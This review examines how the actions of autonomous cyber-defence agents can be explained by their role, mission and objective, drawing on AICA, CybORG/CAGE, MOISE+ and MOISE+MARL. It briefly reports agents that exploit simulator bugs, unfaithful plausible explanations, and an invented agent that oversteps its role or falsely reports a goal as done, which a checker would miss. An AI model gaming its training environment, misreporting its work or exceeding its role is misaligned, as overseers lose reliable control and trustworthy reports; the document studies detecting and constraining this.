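# Explaining what autonomous cyber-defence agents do: roles, missions and objectives

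## What autonomous defence agents do and what an analyst needs to know

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is software that observes a computer network, chooses defensive actions and carries them out without a person ordering each one. It may run on a single machine, on a server that oversees one segment of an office network, or aboard a vehicle or drone. On a large network, several agents may share the work, each defending its own part. A human analyst supervises them, reviews what they did and can overrule them. But the agents act faster than the analyst can read. Most of those in the research literature also learned their behaviour by trial and error, so no designer wrote down why a given alert should lead to a given response. Researchers are looking for ways to explain the agents' actions. One approach relates each action to the agent's role in the team, the mission it has committed to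 and the objective that mission serves.

What an agent can observe depends on where it runs. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) sorts the possible inputs into five kinds: network traffic, event logs, hardware readings such as processor load or temperature, traces from inside the operating system, and high-level inputs such as data on missions and goals. It calls the high-level inputs "essential in contextualizing other measurements". An agent usually has a short list of possible actions, and nearly all of them have drawbacks.

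| Action | What it does | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects alerts and changes nothing | Time in which an intruder may spread |
| Analyse | Inspects one machine for signs of compromise | A turn that another machine may have needed |
| Block | Stops traffic from an address or between two parts of the network | Legitimate users may lose the connection too |
| Restore | Returns a machine to an earlier, clean state | Whoever uses the machine loses service, and sometimes work |
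| Place a decoy | Sets up a false service for an intruder to attack | A turn, and some upkeep |

### From a NATO workshop to a reference architecture

Much of the idea of autonomous cyber-defence agents was developed in a NATO research group, IST-152, which began work in September 2016 and held a workshop in Prague in October 2017. The participants began with the problem that malware was becoming able to act on its own while defenders still analysed and removed it largely by hand. They sketched an agent that responds to intrusions, looks for problems before they start and exchanges information with other agents and with people, including alerts about what it has done and what effects to expect. One decision procedure in the workshop report has six stages, the fourth of which is escalation to a human operator. The agent skips this stage when it has no link to a person or no time to wait for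 one.

The group's main product was the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) reference architecture, a common blueprint on which NATO countries could build compatible agents. Scientists from 11 countries worked on it until September 2019, according to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019). *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) sets out the full design. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) bases the military case for it on vehicles that operate in silence or with poor bandwidth, have no specialist on board, and face attacks that unfold faster than people decide. These conditions also keep an analyst from watching the agent at work, so most explanation has to happen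 afterwards.

An AICA agent has five functions: sensing, planning, collaboration, execution and learning. It first compares the current state of its surroundings with patterns it has learned. A suspicious match triggers planning, which searches a repertoire of responses and proposes one or more plans. An action selector then weighs these plans against the agent's current goals and practical constraints, removes what does not fit, adds precautions and passes on a plan to execute. At any stage the agent may consult other agents, a command centre or a person. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), the introduction to a later book on the concept, calls the agent "a doer, not merely a watcher", in contrast to existing security tools.

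This design stores the agent's goals in a separate component, which the action selector reads. That is important for explanation because an engineer could log which goal was active when the agent chose a plan, and an analyst could read the log later. The trained agents that later dominated research have no such component.

The NATO group also foresaw agents working in teams. Theron and colleagues describe these teams as either swarms, which coordinate horizontally, or cohorts, which coordinate vertically, with members sharing the same role or having different ones. A team may show emergent behaviour, defined as "performances that are not explicitly expressed in individual agents' goals, missions and rules". They regarded this as a likely advantage because it would be hard for enemy software to predict. It is also hard for friendly analysts to predict, even if they read each agent's goals.

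### How far such agents are in use

*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) found from a literature review and expert interviews that nobody had put an autonomous cyber-defence agent into operation. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) still reported no practical use.

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) distinguishes three levels of autonomy. Automation that follows fixed playbooks at machine speed is already routine. Systems that adapt their response to context, within tight limits, are beginning to appear. Agents that choose among responses without a person approving the choice were still "largely conceptual or early stage" in July 2026. In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom told organisations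 to use agents built on large language models only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks (*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026).

In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) cite an attack that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a language model broke into several networks with little human direction. They expect defenders to need equally fast agents, but they also list obstacles to using them. Training simulators differ from real networks, an agent built for one size of network does not carry over to another, and operators cannot see why a trained agent acts as it does. Operators need to understand an agent's actions because a wrong one may disrupt friendly systems or open a gap for the attacker. Since these agents have had so little operational use, most of what researchers know about explaining them comes from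 simulators.

### How an agent learns to defend

Most of the agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives an observation and a number called the reward, and acts again, over many thousands of practice runs. What it ends up with is a policy: a rule that picks an action from what the agent observes. The record of observations and actions in one run is a trajectory. Training adjusts the policy to maximise not the next reward but the discounted sum of all later ones,

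Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give a typical set of rewards: −2 when a host (any machine on the network) is compromised, −1 for restoring one, and +0.1 for leaving things alone. Suppose the agent is unsure whether a host is compromised and only the next step counts. Waiting yields 0.1 − 2p on average, where p is the chance that the host is compromised, and restoring yields −1, so restoring is the better choice once p exceeds 55 per cent. If an untreated compromise would lose the agent 2 points on each of five steps, with no discounting, the threshold drops to 11 per cent. An analyst might find either figure a sensible reason for wiping a server, but the trained agent is a neural network, and any threshold is implicit in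 its weights rather than stored as a figure.

This kind of uncertainty is normal because a defender never sees the whole network, a condition researchers call partial observation. In the second CAGE challenge, one of a series of public competitions, the agent learns only whether an attacker scanned or exploited each host in the last turn and how badly the host is compromised. Oesch and colleagues point out that by default this defender sees every move the attacker makes. When they substituted detection rates they considered realistic, such as 50 per cent for a new user account and 5 per cent for a new session, the agents' performance changed markedly.

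Teams bring further complications. Oesch and colleagues favour several specialised agents over one large one, since an agent with fewer possible actions is easier to train and test, and a security team can replace it without disturbing the rest. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains such agents together. Its standard model for a cooperating team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a common form it has seven parts, ⟨S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, γ⟩, with i running over the agents:

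- S, the set of possible states of the whole network, including what the attacker has done;
- Aᵢ, the actions open to agent i;
- T, the probability of each next state, given the present state and the actions of all agents together;
- R, the reward, one number for the whole team;
- Ωᵢ, the observations that agent i can receive;
- O, the probability that the agents receive particular observations, given the state and their actions;
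- γ, the discount factor.

Each agent chooses its actions using only its own past observations, and training searches for the set of policies that together give the team the most reward. So an action that looks wrong in one agent's log may look right once the analyst has every agent's log. A high shared reward doesn't show which agent's action produced it. The model's seven parts don't include roles, missions or goals, so these have to come from outside the model, for example from MOISE+, a notation for describing how a team of agents is organised.

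### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

The usual test bed is CybORG (the Cyber Operations Research Gym), an open-source environment. In it, "blue" agents defend a network against "red" attackers, often with "green" agents standing in for ordinary users. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) treats CybORG as the field's standard benchmark. It has a simulated mode, which is crude but fast enough for training, and an emulated mode, which runs on virtual machines.

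The CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges build on it. The first two required entrants to build a single defender for a small enterprise network. The third required several defenders to protect a network of drones (*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, 2023). *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) presents the fourth, which returns to an enterprise network but divides it among a team of defenders. Over episodes of 500 steps, they must remove attackers and protect critical services while keeping the network available to its users. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) attributes the difficulty of this task to limited communication between defenders, a partial view of the network and a shared reward. These features make CAGE 4 well suited to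 studying explanations of teamwork.

It is still a simulator, and simulators have faults that agents learn to exploit. Hicks and colleagues warn of agents that perform very well by exploiting these faults and then behave unpredictably on a real network. *CybORG++* (2024) documents a number of bugs in CAGE 2, including defensive actions that did not work as intended. For example, a decoy for the file-transfer program Vsftpd registered as a decoy for the web server Apache.

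### What an analyst asks

In an invented case on a network like CAGE 4's, the agent that guards the office machines blocks traffic to the server segment during the night. Two steps later, the agent that guards the servers restores a database host. In the morning, users complain about the outage, and the analyst opens the logs.

The analyst may ask three questions about the block. The first is why the office agent blocked the traffic instead of continuing to monitor or analysing a machine. The answer depends on what the agent observed and how its policy ranked the alternatives. The second is why this agent acted, since the threatened asset was a server. Containment may be part of the office agent's role, or the agent may simply have been the one that received the alert. The third is what the block was for. If it was meant to keep the intruder from returning while the other agent cleaned the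 database, it served a team goal and, through it, the network's operational mission, which here is to keep the database available. Each question needs its own answer, because even a full account of which alert triggered the block would not let her tell the users' manager what the outage had achieved.

Even if each action makes sense alone, the analyst may not know whether the two were part of a coordinated plan or merely coincided. To find out, she needs to compare the trajectories of both agents and determine whether the server agent would have restored the host without the block. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a similar problem with agents that approve payments or update records. When a chain of planning, retrieval and execution agents, each with a narrow task, produces a wrong result, "fragmented logs" and opaque reasoning make it hard to establish which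 agent caused it.

Any explanation the analyst receives may also be plausible without being faithful. Such an explanation gives a reason that a competent person would accept, but not what actually produced the action. For example, suppose an agent trained in the environment with the Vsftpd bug keeps placing the file-transfer decoy. "It set a trap for an intruder looking for file servers" sounds right to anyone who knows cyber defence. But if the agent learned this habit because of how the simulator mislabelled the decoy, the explanation is false and will mislead the analyst about what the agent will do on a real network.

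The risk is greatest with post-hoc explanations, which are built afterwards from the model or its behaviour without changing how the agent decides. One way to check such an explanation is to alter the supposed cause and see whether the action changes. This check is more necessary for agents built on language models, because they can easily produce plausible explanations in fluent prose.

### Who requires explanations

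Defence organisations have committed to explainable AI in general terms. One of the six principles in NATO's 2021 AI strategy is "Explainability and Traceability", which requires applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with review procedures and with verification by NATO or member states. NATO's revised strategy keeps all six principles and adds plans for shared testing and assessment tools, and a separate NATO text applies the principles to AI-enabled autonomous systems. These documents don't specify how much understanding is appropriate or who needs to have it.

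*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive from Britain's Ministry of Defence, goes into more detail, stating that "AI-enabled systems, and their outputs, must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals". Project teams must identify each group that deals with the system and work out what level of understanding it needs, so an analyst on shift and an accident investigator could be entitled to different explanations. The directive acknowledges that explaining how a system reached an individual decision can be "difficult or impossible". In those cases it relies on testing, which lets people judge the system's overall risk and performance. That may satisfy whoever approves the purchase, but it does little to help an analyst understand why a system blocked a network segment and restored a database. The directive is weaker still where one AI interacts with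 others. It says the AI's behaviour "should be understood in the system of systems context", using "should" for good practice and "must" for obligations.

Demands specific to cyber defence focus on records. Lohn and colleagues concluded from their interviews that a defence system must log and archive its agents' "decisions and rationale" for later review, even when events move too fast for people to follow. Yazdinejad and colleagues accept that transparency at machine speed depends on audits, in which investigators reconstruct the reasoning from logs, model states and measurements. Decisions are easy to log, but a trained policy does not produce a rationale, so somebody has to derive one.

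The 2026 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners comes closest to meeting the needs of someone supervising a team, though it concerns language-model agents and its recommendations are not binding. It calls for "unified audit logs for all inter-agent interactions" and for interpretability tools that show the reasoning behind decisions. The agencies concede that comprehensive logs grow large and repetitive, which makes useful information hard to find. They also advise developers to separate duties by giving agents clearly bounded roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", so that a log entry can at least show whether an agent stayed within its role.

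## How an action is tied to a role, a mission and an objective

An analyst can learn from a label such as "Actuator" what kinds of action an agent may take, but not the purpose of a particular action. To learn that, she needs a written account of the team's roles and goals and how they connect. MOISE+ is a notation for writing such an account. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002) designed it for teams of software agents of any kind, and used a football team as their example in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*.

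MOISE+ combines roles with plans because a team that has only plans gets no guidance when none of them fits the situation, while one with only roles must work out a new joint plan each time and keeps no record of the ones that worked. An organisational specification in MOISE+ therefore has a structural part for the roles, a functional part for the goals and plans, and a deontic part that connects roles to goals through obligations and permissions.

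### The three parts of MOISE+

In the structural part, a role is a set of constraints that an agent accepts when it joins a group in that role. Roles can inherit from one another. For example, an attacker is a kind of player, so whatever holds for players holds for attackers. Some roles are abstract, which means that no agent can hold them and they exist only to pass on their properties. Three types of link can connect roles. Acquaintance allows the holder of one role to keep information about the holders of another, communication allows it to send them messages, and authority allows it to control them. Authority implies communication, which implies acquaintance. The designer also sets how many agents each role needs, and an agent may hold two roles only if the designer has declared them compatible.

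The functional part starts from the team's overall goal and divides it into smaller goals, which form a tree. Each plan joins a goal to the ones below it with one of three operators:

- sequence, written g₀ = g₁, g₂: the team achieves g₁ and then g₂;
- choice, written g₀ = g₁ | g₂: it achieves exactly one of them;
- parallel, written g₀ = g₁ ‖ g₂: it achieves both, possibly at the same time.

The designer then groups the goals into missions. An agent that commits to a mission commits to every goal in it, but pursues each one only after the team has achieved the goals that must come first. The designer can rank missions to set which has priority when an agent could commit to either of two. A plan can also have a success rate, which is updated with experience. A rate of 0.85 means that completing the plan's steps achieves the main goal with 85 per cent certainty. *Moise tutorial* (Hübner, Sichman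 and Boissier, 2010), a later manual, distinguishes achievement goals, which an agent completes and reports, from maintenance goals, which it pursues for as long as the plan is running.

The deontic part has two kinds of rule. With ρ for a role, m for a mission and t for a period of time,

obl(ρ, m, t) means that whoever holds ρ must commit to m during t;

per(ρ, m, t) means that whoever holds ρ may commit to m during t.

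Every obligation is also a permission, and roles inherit both. These rules connect roles to missions, not to single actions. An explanation therefore has to go from the action to the goal it achieves, then up the tree to the objective, and across to the mission and the role.

In the tutorial's small example, three agents write a scientific paper together. When a goal is due, the software sends it to the responsible agent along with the associated mission, role and group. One sample agent prints that it is writing the conclusion "because I play" a given role in a given group.

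### The simpler Agent/Group/Role model

Agent/Group/Role (AGR) has roles but no goal tree or missions. In *From Agents to Organizations*, Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel (2003) deliberately left out goals, beliefs and intentions so that any agent could join, whether "as reactive as an ant, or as clever as a human". Every agent belongs to at least one group and holds a role there. Two agents may communicate only if they share a group, and outsiders cannot see how a group is organised. A designer can make one role a condition for another, for example by requiring the director of a laboratory to be a researcher there too.

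An AGR record would show an analyst which agents could talk to each other and in what roles, but she would have to guess the purpose. In *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Soulé, Jamont and colleagues chose MOISE+ over AGR for their work on trained agents because MOISE+ describes structure and function in more detail. They also call AGR informal, which is a little harsh, since Ferber and colleagues state its rules as logical axioms.

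### A malware incident and its specification

In an invented network, an operations server relays commands to a fleet of drones. Agent A has the role of host responder and guards the office PCs. Agent B, the gatekeeper, guards the servers, including one that checks the drone operators' logins, and the traffic into them. Agent C, the watcher, guards the operations server.

At two in the morning, A inspects a PC after an alert and finds malware. A warns B, and B blocks traffic from the office to the servers. A restores the PC to a clean state. B checks its login server, finds it clean and reopens the traffic. C keeps watch throughout but does not need to act. The team has two missions, "contain" and "recover", and its objective is to keep the operations server available.

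The structural part of the specification is short. An abstract role, defender, passes its properties on to the other three. A communication link from defender to defender lets every agent message every other, and there are no authority links. Each role has exactly one holder. Assume that the following plan starts at the first alert:

- g₀, the incident is over and the operations server is available = g₁, g₂
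- g₁, the intruder is contained = g₃, g₄, g₅
- g₂, normal service is back = g₆, g₉
- g₆, the machines are safe = g₇ ‖ g₈

Goal g₆ is there only because a MOISE+ plan can use just one operator. The remaining goals belong to missions as follows.

| Mission | Role | Goals | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain | Host responder | g₃, find the infected machine; g₄, warn the gatekeeper | Must commit, at all hours |
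| Contain | Gatekeeper | g₅, block office traffic | Must commit, at all hours |
| Contain | Watcher | Keep the operations server under watch (a maintenance goal) | Must commit, at all hours |
| Recover | Host responder | g₇, restore the infected PC | Must commit from 18:00 to 08:00; may commit at other times |
| Recover | Gatekeeper | g₈, check the server and find it clean; g₉, reopen office traffic | Must commit, at all hours |

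Strictly, these are five missions. An agent that commits to a mission commits to every goal in it, so "contain" and "recover" each need a separate version for each role. The host responder's part of "recover" has two rules, obl(host responder, recover-PC, 18:00–08:00) and per(host responder, recover-PC, 08:00–18:00). During the day, A can choose whether to restore a PC, because restoring it can destroy its user's work.

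With the specification and a log of who did what, a program can produce an explanation for every step.

| Action | Explanation |
|---|---|
| A inspects the PC and finds malware | As host responder, A must help to contain an intruder, and finding the infected machine is the first step |
| A warns B | The next step in containment is to warn the gatekeeper. A has a communication link to B but no authority over it, so it cannot order the block |
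| B blocks office traffic | As gatekeeper, B must help to contain the intruder. The block fell due once A had given the warning, and it protects the operations server |
| A restores the PC | Containment was complete, so recovery could begin. At two in the morning A has to take part in it |
| B checks its server | This is B's first step in recovery. It could run alongside A's restoration of the PC |
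| B reopens traffic | The PC and the server were both safe, so the last step of recovery fell due |

The analyst now knows why it was B that acted and what the outage achieved, and can tell the users' manager. The specification also helps explain why something did not happen. For example, B did not lift the block after A had restored the PC because B had not yet finished checking its server. In *Exploiting the MAOP Approach for Multi-Level Explainability of Multi-Agent Systems*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues give a similar example from a simulated building project, where the rule obliging the bricklayer to lay floors was inactive because nobody had finished preparing the site.

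Yan and colleagues propose building such explanations from logs and wording them differently for developers, designers and end users. A developer would read about variables in the organisation software, a designer about roles and norms, and the person paying for the house about floors that took longer than expected. In the malware incident, the explanation for the users' manager could leave out the word "gatekeeper".

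The example's goal tree covers more than many real defence teams do. Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2023), in *De l’Organisation des Systèmes Multi-Agents de Cyber-defense*, reviewed multi-agent systems for cyber defence and found that more than half concentrated on detecting attacks. A specification for a system focused on detection might end at g₃.

### Checking an action against the specification

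Now suppose that B blocks the traffic as before, but then restores its login server without checking it, and reopens the traffic.

*Moise specifications*, a draft by Hübner (2013), lists the conditions that count as violations in MOISE software. They include reporting a goal as achieved before it is due, committing to a mission closed to the agent's role, reporting a goal the agent never committed to, and missing a deadline. By default the software blocks the offending step, but the designer can instead have it oblige the holder of some role to deal with the violation.

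Under these rules, the software detects the violation if B reports only that it has reopened the traffic, because g₉ is not due until g₈ is complete. But if B reports g₈ as complete without having checked anything, the software accepts the report and finds no violation. In either case, the software does not flag the restoration itself, because a MOISE+ specification has no list of actions.

The designer can add a list of the actions a role allows. The gatekeeper's list might include blocking, checking and reopening, and allow restoring a server only after a check has found malware. A program that compares the log with this list would flag B's restoration immediately. Soulé and colleagues write rules of this kind for trained agents so that the rules can also be enforced during learning.

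The flag means only that B stepped outside its role. Wiping the server at once may still have been the better decision if B had strong signs of an intrusion, because a check can miss well-hidden malware. That depends on how likely an infection was, and a MOISE+ specification contains no probabilities. An action can also comply with the specification without being sensible. If A raised a false alarm at noon and B cut off the whole office in response, both agents would have kept every rule.

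### Explaining one agent by its goals and beliefs

An older way of explaining agents needs no written organisation. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents store their beliefs and goals as explicit items in a program. They update their beliefs from what they observe, select plans that suit their goals and beliefs, commit to one, and carry out its next step. To explain an action, a program can look up the goals and beliefs that led to it.

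It still has to choose among them, because a full trace is long and mostly irrelevant. B's block in the malware incident could be explained by the goal just above the action (containing the intruder), by the goal above that (keeping the operations server available), by B's belief that a PC was infected, or by what comes next, since B needed the block in place before it could safely check its own server.

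*Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, by Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, reports three experiments on which kind of explanation people prefer. The agents played characters in training simulations, and the participants judged which explanations would be useful to a trainee.

Eight navy instructors, all experts in fighting fires on ships, took part in the first experiment. They first wrote their own explanations for 12 actions. Of the 88 explanations, 62 contained a single goal or belief and 26 contained two. The instructors then chose among ready-made explanations. For actions in a fixed sequence, they chose goals 72 per cent of the time and beliefs 28 per cent.

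In the second experiment, 20 people with no knowledge of firefighting chose explanations for the actions of a fire crew's leader. They chose the belief behind the action 85 per cent of the time when the leader had picked one of several alternatives, and 97 per cent of the time when the action was necessary only under certain conditions. In the third experiment, 30 people who knew how to make pancakes rated explanations of a simulated cook's actions. They rated goals above beliefs, but by only 0.1 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale, and no kind of explanation averaged more than 3.4.

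Harbers and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the task may explain the difference, because experts think about the wider purpose, while newcomers can guess the purpose and need to hear about the situation. The evidence is thin, because the experiments also differed in subject, method and kinds of action. The fairest comparison is between the first two experiments, limited to actions of the same kind. When several steps were all necessary but could be done in any order, the instructors chose a goal above the action 83 per cent of the time and the newcomers 41 per cent. For steps in a fixed sequence the gap was smaller, with 72 per cent for instructors and 57 per cent for newcomers. If the pattern holds in security work, an analyst who knows the team's plan well will want to hear which mission an action served, and a new colleague will want to hear about the alert.

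Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short. Their participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included "valuings", which are what the agent counted for or against its options. For B's restoration of the server, a valuing might be that B valued removing every trace of an intruder above keeping logins running. MOISE+ helps little here because its ranking of missions shows which one comes first but doesn't give a reason.

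Explaining an agent's goals and beliefs can also help people and agents work together. Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, using a game in which players fetch coloured blocks from rooms and deliver them in a set order. Players cannot see one another, so two may search the same room or fetch the same block unless they exchange messages. Explanations improved people's experience of the game but did not always improve the team's performance, although the researchers had expected people who understood an agent's actions and reasons to coordinate with it better.

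In the game, each explanation covered a single agent's behaviour. Yan, Nardin and colleagues argue in *Perspectives on the Explanation of Organizations in Multi-Agent Systems* that explaining each agent separately does not explain the team. Their example is a company whose productivity falls because one person postpones a task while another follows a new procedure. Each has a reason for their own action, but nobody intended the fall. They found no earlier study that directly addressed how to explain an organisation of agents. In the malware incident, B's beliefs and goals would explain the block, but only the shared goal tree shows how A restoring the PC and B checking the server together allowed the traffic to reopen.

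### From a host to the operational mission

The goal tree ends with the operations server being available, but the people who fly the drones care about whether they can reach their aircraft. A mission-dependency model links the two. It is a graph that connects hosts to the services they run, services to the tasks they support, and tasks to the operational mission. Some connections are required, and others can substitute for one another.

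Suppose that keeping the drones in contact requires the operations server, the login service and a supply of route updates. Updates normally come from planners in the office, but a field laptop can provide them more slowly. Score each item from 0 (not working) to 1 (working fully). One simple rule gives anything with several requirements the score of its weakest one, and anything with several alternatives the score of its best. If the laptop does 70 per cent of the planners' job, then

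mission = min(operations server, logins, max(office updates, 0.7 × laptop)).

On a normal day, every item and the mission score 1. When B blocks office traffic, the updates from the office fall to 0, the laptop takes over and the mission drops to 0.7. If B also restores the login server, nobody can log in until the restoration finishes, and the mission drops to 0. The dependency model shows how much the restoration harmed the mission, which the role rules could not show beyond marking it as irregular. Weighing that harm against the danger of an infected server still requires an estimate of how likely an infection was.

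Planners for US military cyber protection teams do this kind of mapping before a mission. They work with the network's owners and the people who depend on it to identify the most important components, which they call key terrain, and to trace how data flows between them.

An explanation that goes this far has to make sense to people in different professions. In *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues describe how security analysts and operational staff interpret the same data differently, because the analysts know the signs of an attack and the operational staff know the constraints of the business. They want defence agents to provide "bilingual explanations". For B's block, the analyst would read that office traffic could carry malware to the servers, and the drone operators would read that route updates will be slow until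 B has checked the login server.

### Where the chain breaks

An action can serve two missions at once. B's block contains the intruder, but it also protects the recovery, because a server that B has just checked could be infected again through an open connection. The specification assigns the block only to the "contain" mission. An analyst who is told only about that mission might lift the block as soon as the PC is clean, while B is still checking the server. MOISE+ lets a designer place one goal in several missions, and an explanation should then list them all. Ranking the missions wouldn't show which one a particular action served, because the ranking only determines which mission an agent takes up first.

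Dependency maps also go out of date. Planners in US cyber protection teams often start from old or wrong information, and some receive no network map at all. If somebody moved the login service to another machine last month, the model would still produce a clear and complete but false explanation that restoring the old machine stops the drones. A date on each connection in the map would at least let the analyst see how old the information is.

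The specification can be just as hard to get right. Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) point out in *A MARL-based Approach for Easing MAS Organization Engineering* that designers of cyber-defence agents lack an intuitive picture of company networks, so they find it hard to decide by hand how a team should divide the work.

The link between an action and its stated role, mission and objective fails most seriously in learned agents. A BDI agent chooses its actions using its goals and beliefs, so an explanation that cites them can give the actual cause of an action. If B learned by reinforcement, its policy turns observations into actions without using any specification. Perhaps it blocks the office whenever traffic from there rises sharply, because in training such a rise often came before a penalty. B would then have blocked the traffic even without A's warning, and it would be wrong to explain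 the block as a response that the warning required. An engineer could test this by replaying the incident in a simulator with the warning removed.

The remaining explanation is what Yan, Nardin and colleagues call a justification, which shows why a decision was good but need not be faithful to how it was made. It still has some use, because the analyst can truthfully tell the manager that the block protected the operations server. But she cannot rely on it to predict what B will do next time. Hübner and colleagues did not claim that she could, and their 2002 paper treats agents as free to follow the rules or not and does not specify how they decide. A designer who wants the specification to predict behaviour has to hold the agents to their roles during training, or infer from their recorded behaviour which roles they have taken on.

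## Training agents to act within their roles

A designer can bring roles into training from outside the agents, with software that removes the actions a role forbids and adds rewards for reaching the role's goals. Soulé and colleagues do this in MOISE+MARL, a framework that combines MOISE+ with multi-agent reinforcement learning. The designer can also build roles into each agent through hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top policy chooses among smaller policies that each have a named job. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to CAGE 4. With both methods, some explanations of the agent's behaviour are faithful because the designer has made them true.

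### From roles and goals to training rules

To a learning algorithm, a role such as "gatekeeper" is only a label. MOISE+MARL gives this label meaning through three functions called constraint guides. The examples below use agent B from the malware incident, the gatekeeper that guards the login server and controls office traffic to the servers.

| Guide | What it does | Example for agent B |
|---|---|---|
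| Role action guide | Takes the agent's trajectory and latest observation, and returns the allowed actions | B may restore the login server only after a check has found malware |
| Role reward guide | Adds a penalty if the agent chooses an action that is not allowed | B loses points for restoring a server it has not checked |
| Goal reward guide | Adds a bonus if the trajectory contains a sequence that marks a goal as reached | B gains points for checking the server and finding it clean |

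The role action guide also returns a constraint hardness, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strictly the software holds the agent to the allowed actions. The default is 1.

Three more functions, called linkers, connect agents to roles, roles to their guides, and goals to their guides. The link between agents and roles is one-to-one. This suits the malware incident, where only one agent holds each role, but a team with two gatekeepers would need two copies of that role.

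MOISE+MARL takes only the roles, missions, obligations and permissions from a MOISE+ specification. Soulé and colleagues consider these sufficient because they think these elements imply the rest, such as communication links and plans, but this is doubtful for plans. In the malware incident, B should reopen the traffic only when both the infected PC and the login server are safe. The software does not read that order from the goal tree, so the designer has to write it into B's guides. The guides use only B's own trajectory, so B also needs a message from agent A to know that the PC is clean.

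A guide has to recognise a great many trajectories, far too many to list. The designer can write a short program for this or use a trajectory pattern, a notation that resembles the search patterns programmers use on text. She first gives each relevant observation and action a label. The pattern

[o₁, a₁, [o₂, a₂]⟨0, 2⟩]⟨1, *⟩

then matches any trajectory that contains, at least once, observation o₁ and action a₁ followed by at most two repetitions of o₂ and a₂. For B's goal of finding the server clean, the pattern could be as simple as [check server, server clean]⟨1, *⟩. A rule for the role action guide pairs a pattern with the latest observation. If B has just checked the server and the latest observation is "malware found", the rule adds "restore server" to the allowed actions.

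An analyst could read such rules, and a program could print the matching rule beside each action in the log. But part of the difficulty is defining labels such as "server clean". In Singh and colleagues' setup of CAGE 4, a defender's observation has between 82 and 210 entries, and somebody has to decide which combinations of them mean that the server is clean.

### The modified value function

A value function gives the total reward that agents can expect from a given state onwards if they keep to their policies. MOISE+MARL changes both the actions and the rewards that enter this calculation. For agents that act in turn, with agent i acting at step t, the value of state sₜ is

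Vᵢ(sₜ) = Σ πᵢ(aₜ | ωₜ) Σ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × [ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + Σₘ vₘ(t) × grgₘ(hₜ₊₁) / (1 − pₘ + ε) + (1 − chₜ) × rrg(ωₜ, aₜ) + Vᵢ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) ]

- πᵢ(aₜ | ωₜ) is the probability that the agent chooses action aₜ after observation ωₜ. The first sum runs over the actions open to it, which may be all actions or only those its role allows.
- T and R are the transition probabilities and the team reward, as in the Dec-POMDP. The second sum averages over the possible next states.
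- The sum over m adds the goal bonuses for each mission that the agent's role obliges or permits it to take on. The factor vₘ(t) is 1 during the period of the obligation or permission and 0 outside it. The term grgₘ(hₜ₊₁) is the weighted total of the bonuses that the trajectory so far, hₜ₊₁, has earned for the mission's goals.
- pₘ is 1 for an obligation and 0 for a permission, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero.
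- rrg is the penalty for an action outside the role, and chₜ is the constraint hardness.
- Vᵢ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) is the value of the next state, in which the next agent acts. The formula has no discount factor, so a reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

A hardness of 1 means that the agent is always restricted to the actions of its role, although the paper contradicts itself on this point. At each step the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. According to the paper's text, the agent is restricted if this number is below the hardness. The condition printed with the formula instead lets the agent choose any action in that case, so a hardness of 1 would remove the constraint altogether. The text must be right, because it calls a role with hardness 1 "strongly constrained", and agents trained at that setting never broke their rules.

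On this reading, the factor 1 − chₜ before the penalty also makes sense. At hardness 1 the agent cannot leave its role, so there is nothing to penalise. As the hardness falls, the restriction weakens and the penalty increasingly replaces it.

Suppose B has just received A's warning. It has five possible actions: monitor, check the server, block traffic, reopen traffic and restore the server. Its role allows the first three, and the hardness is 0.8. On 80 per cent of such occasions the software restricts B to the allowed actions. On the other 20 per cent B can choose any of the five. If it chooses at random, the chance that it leaves its role is

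0.2 × 2/5 = 0.08.

The printed condition would give 0.8 × 2/5 = 0.32. A trained agent does not choose at random, so its actual chance of taking a forbidden action may be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, depending on how strongly its policy favours those actions. Even at 8 per cent per decision, B would have a 57 per cent chance of leaving its role at least once in ten such decisions. An analyst who wants to rely on the role as a fixed limit therefore needs a hardness of 1.

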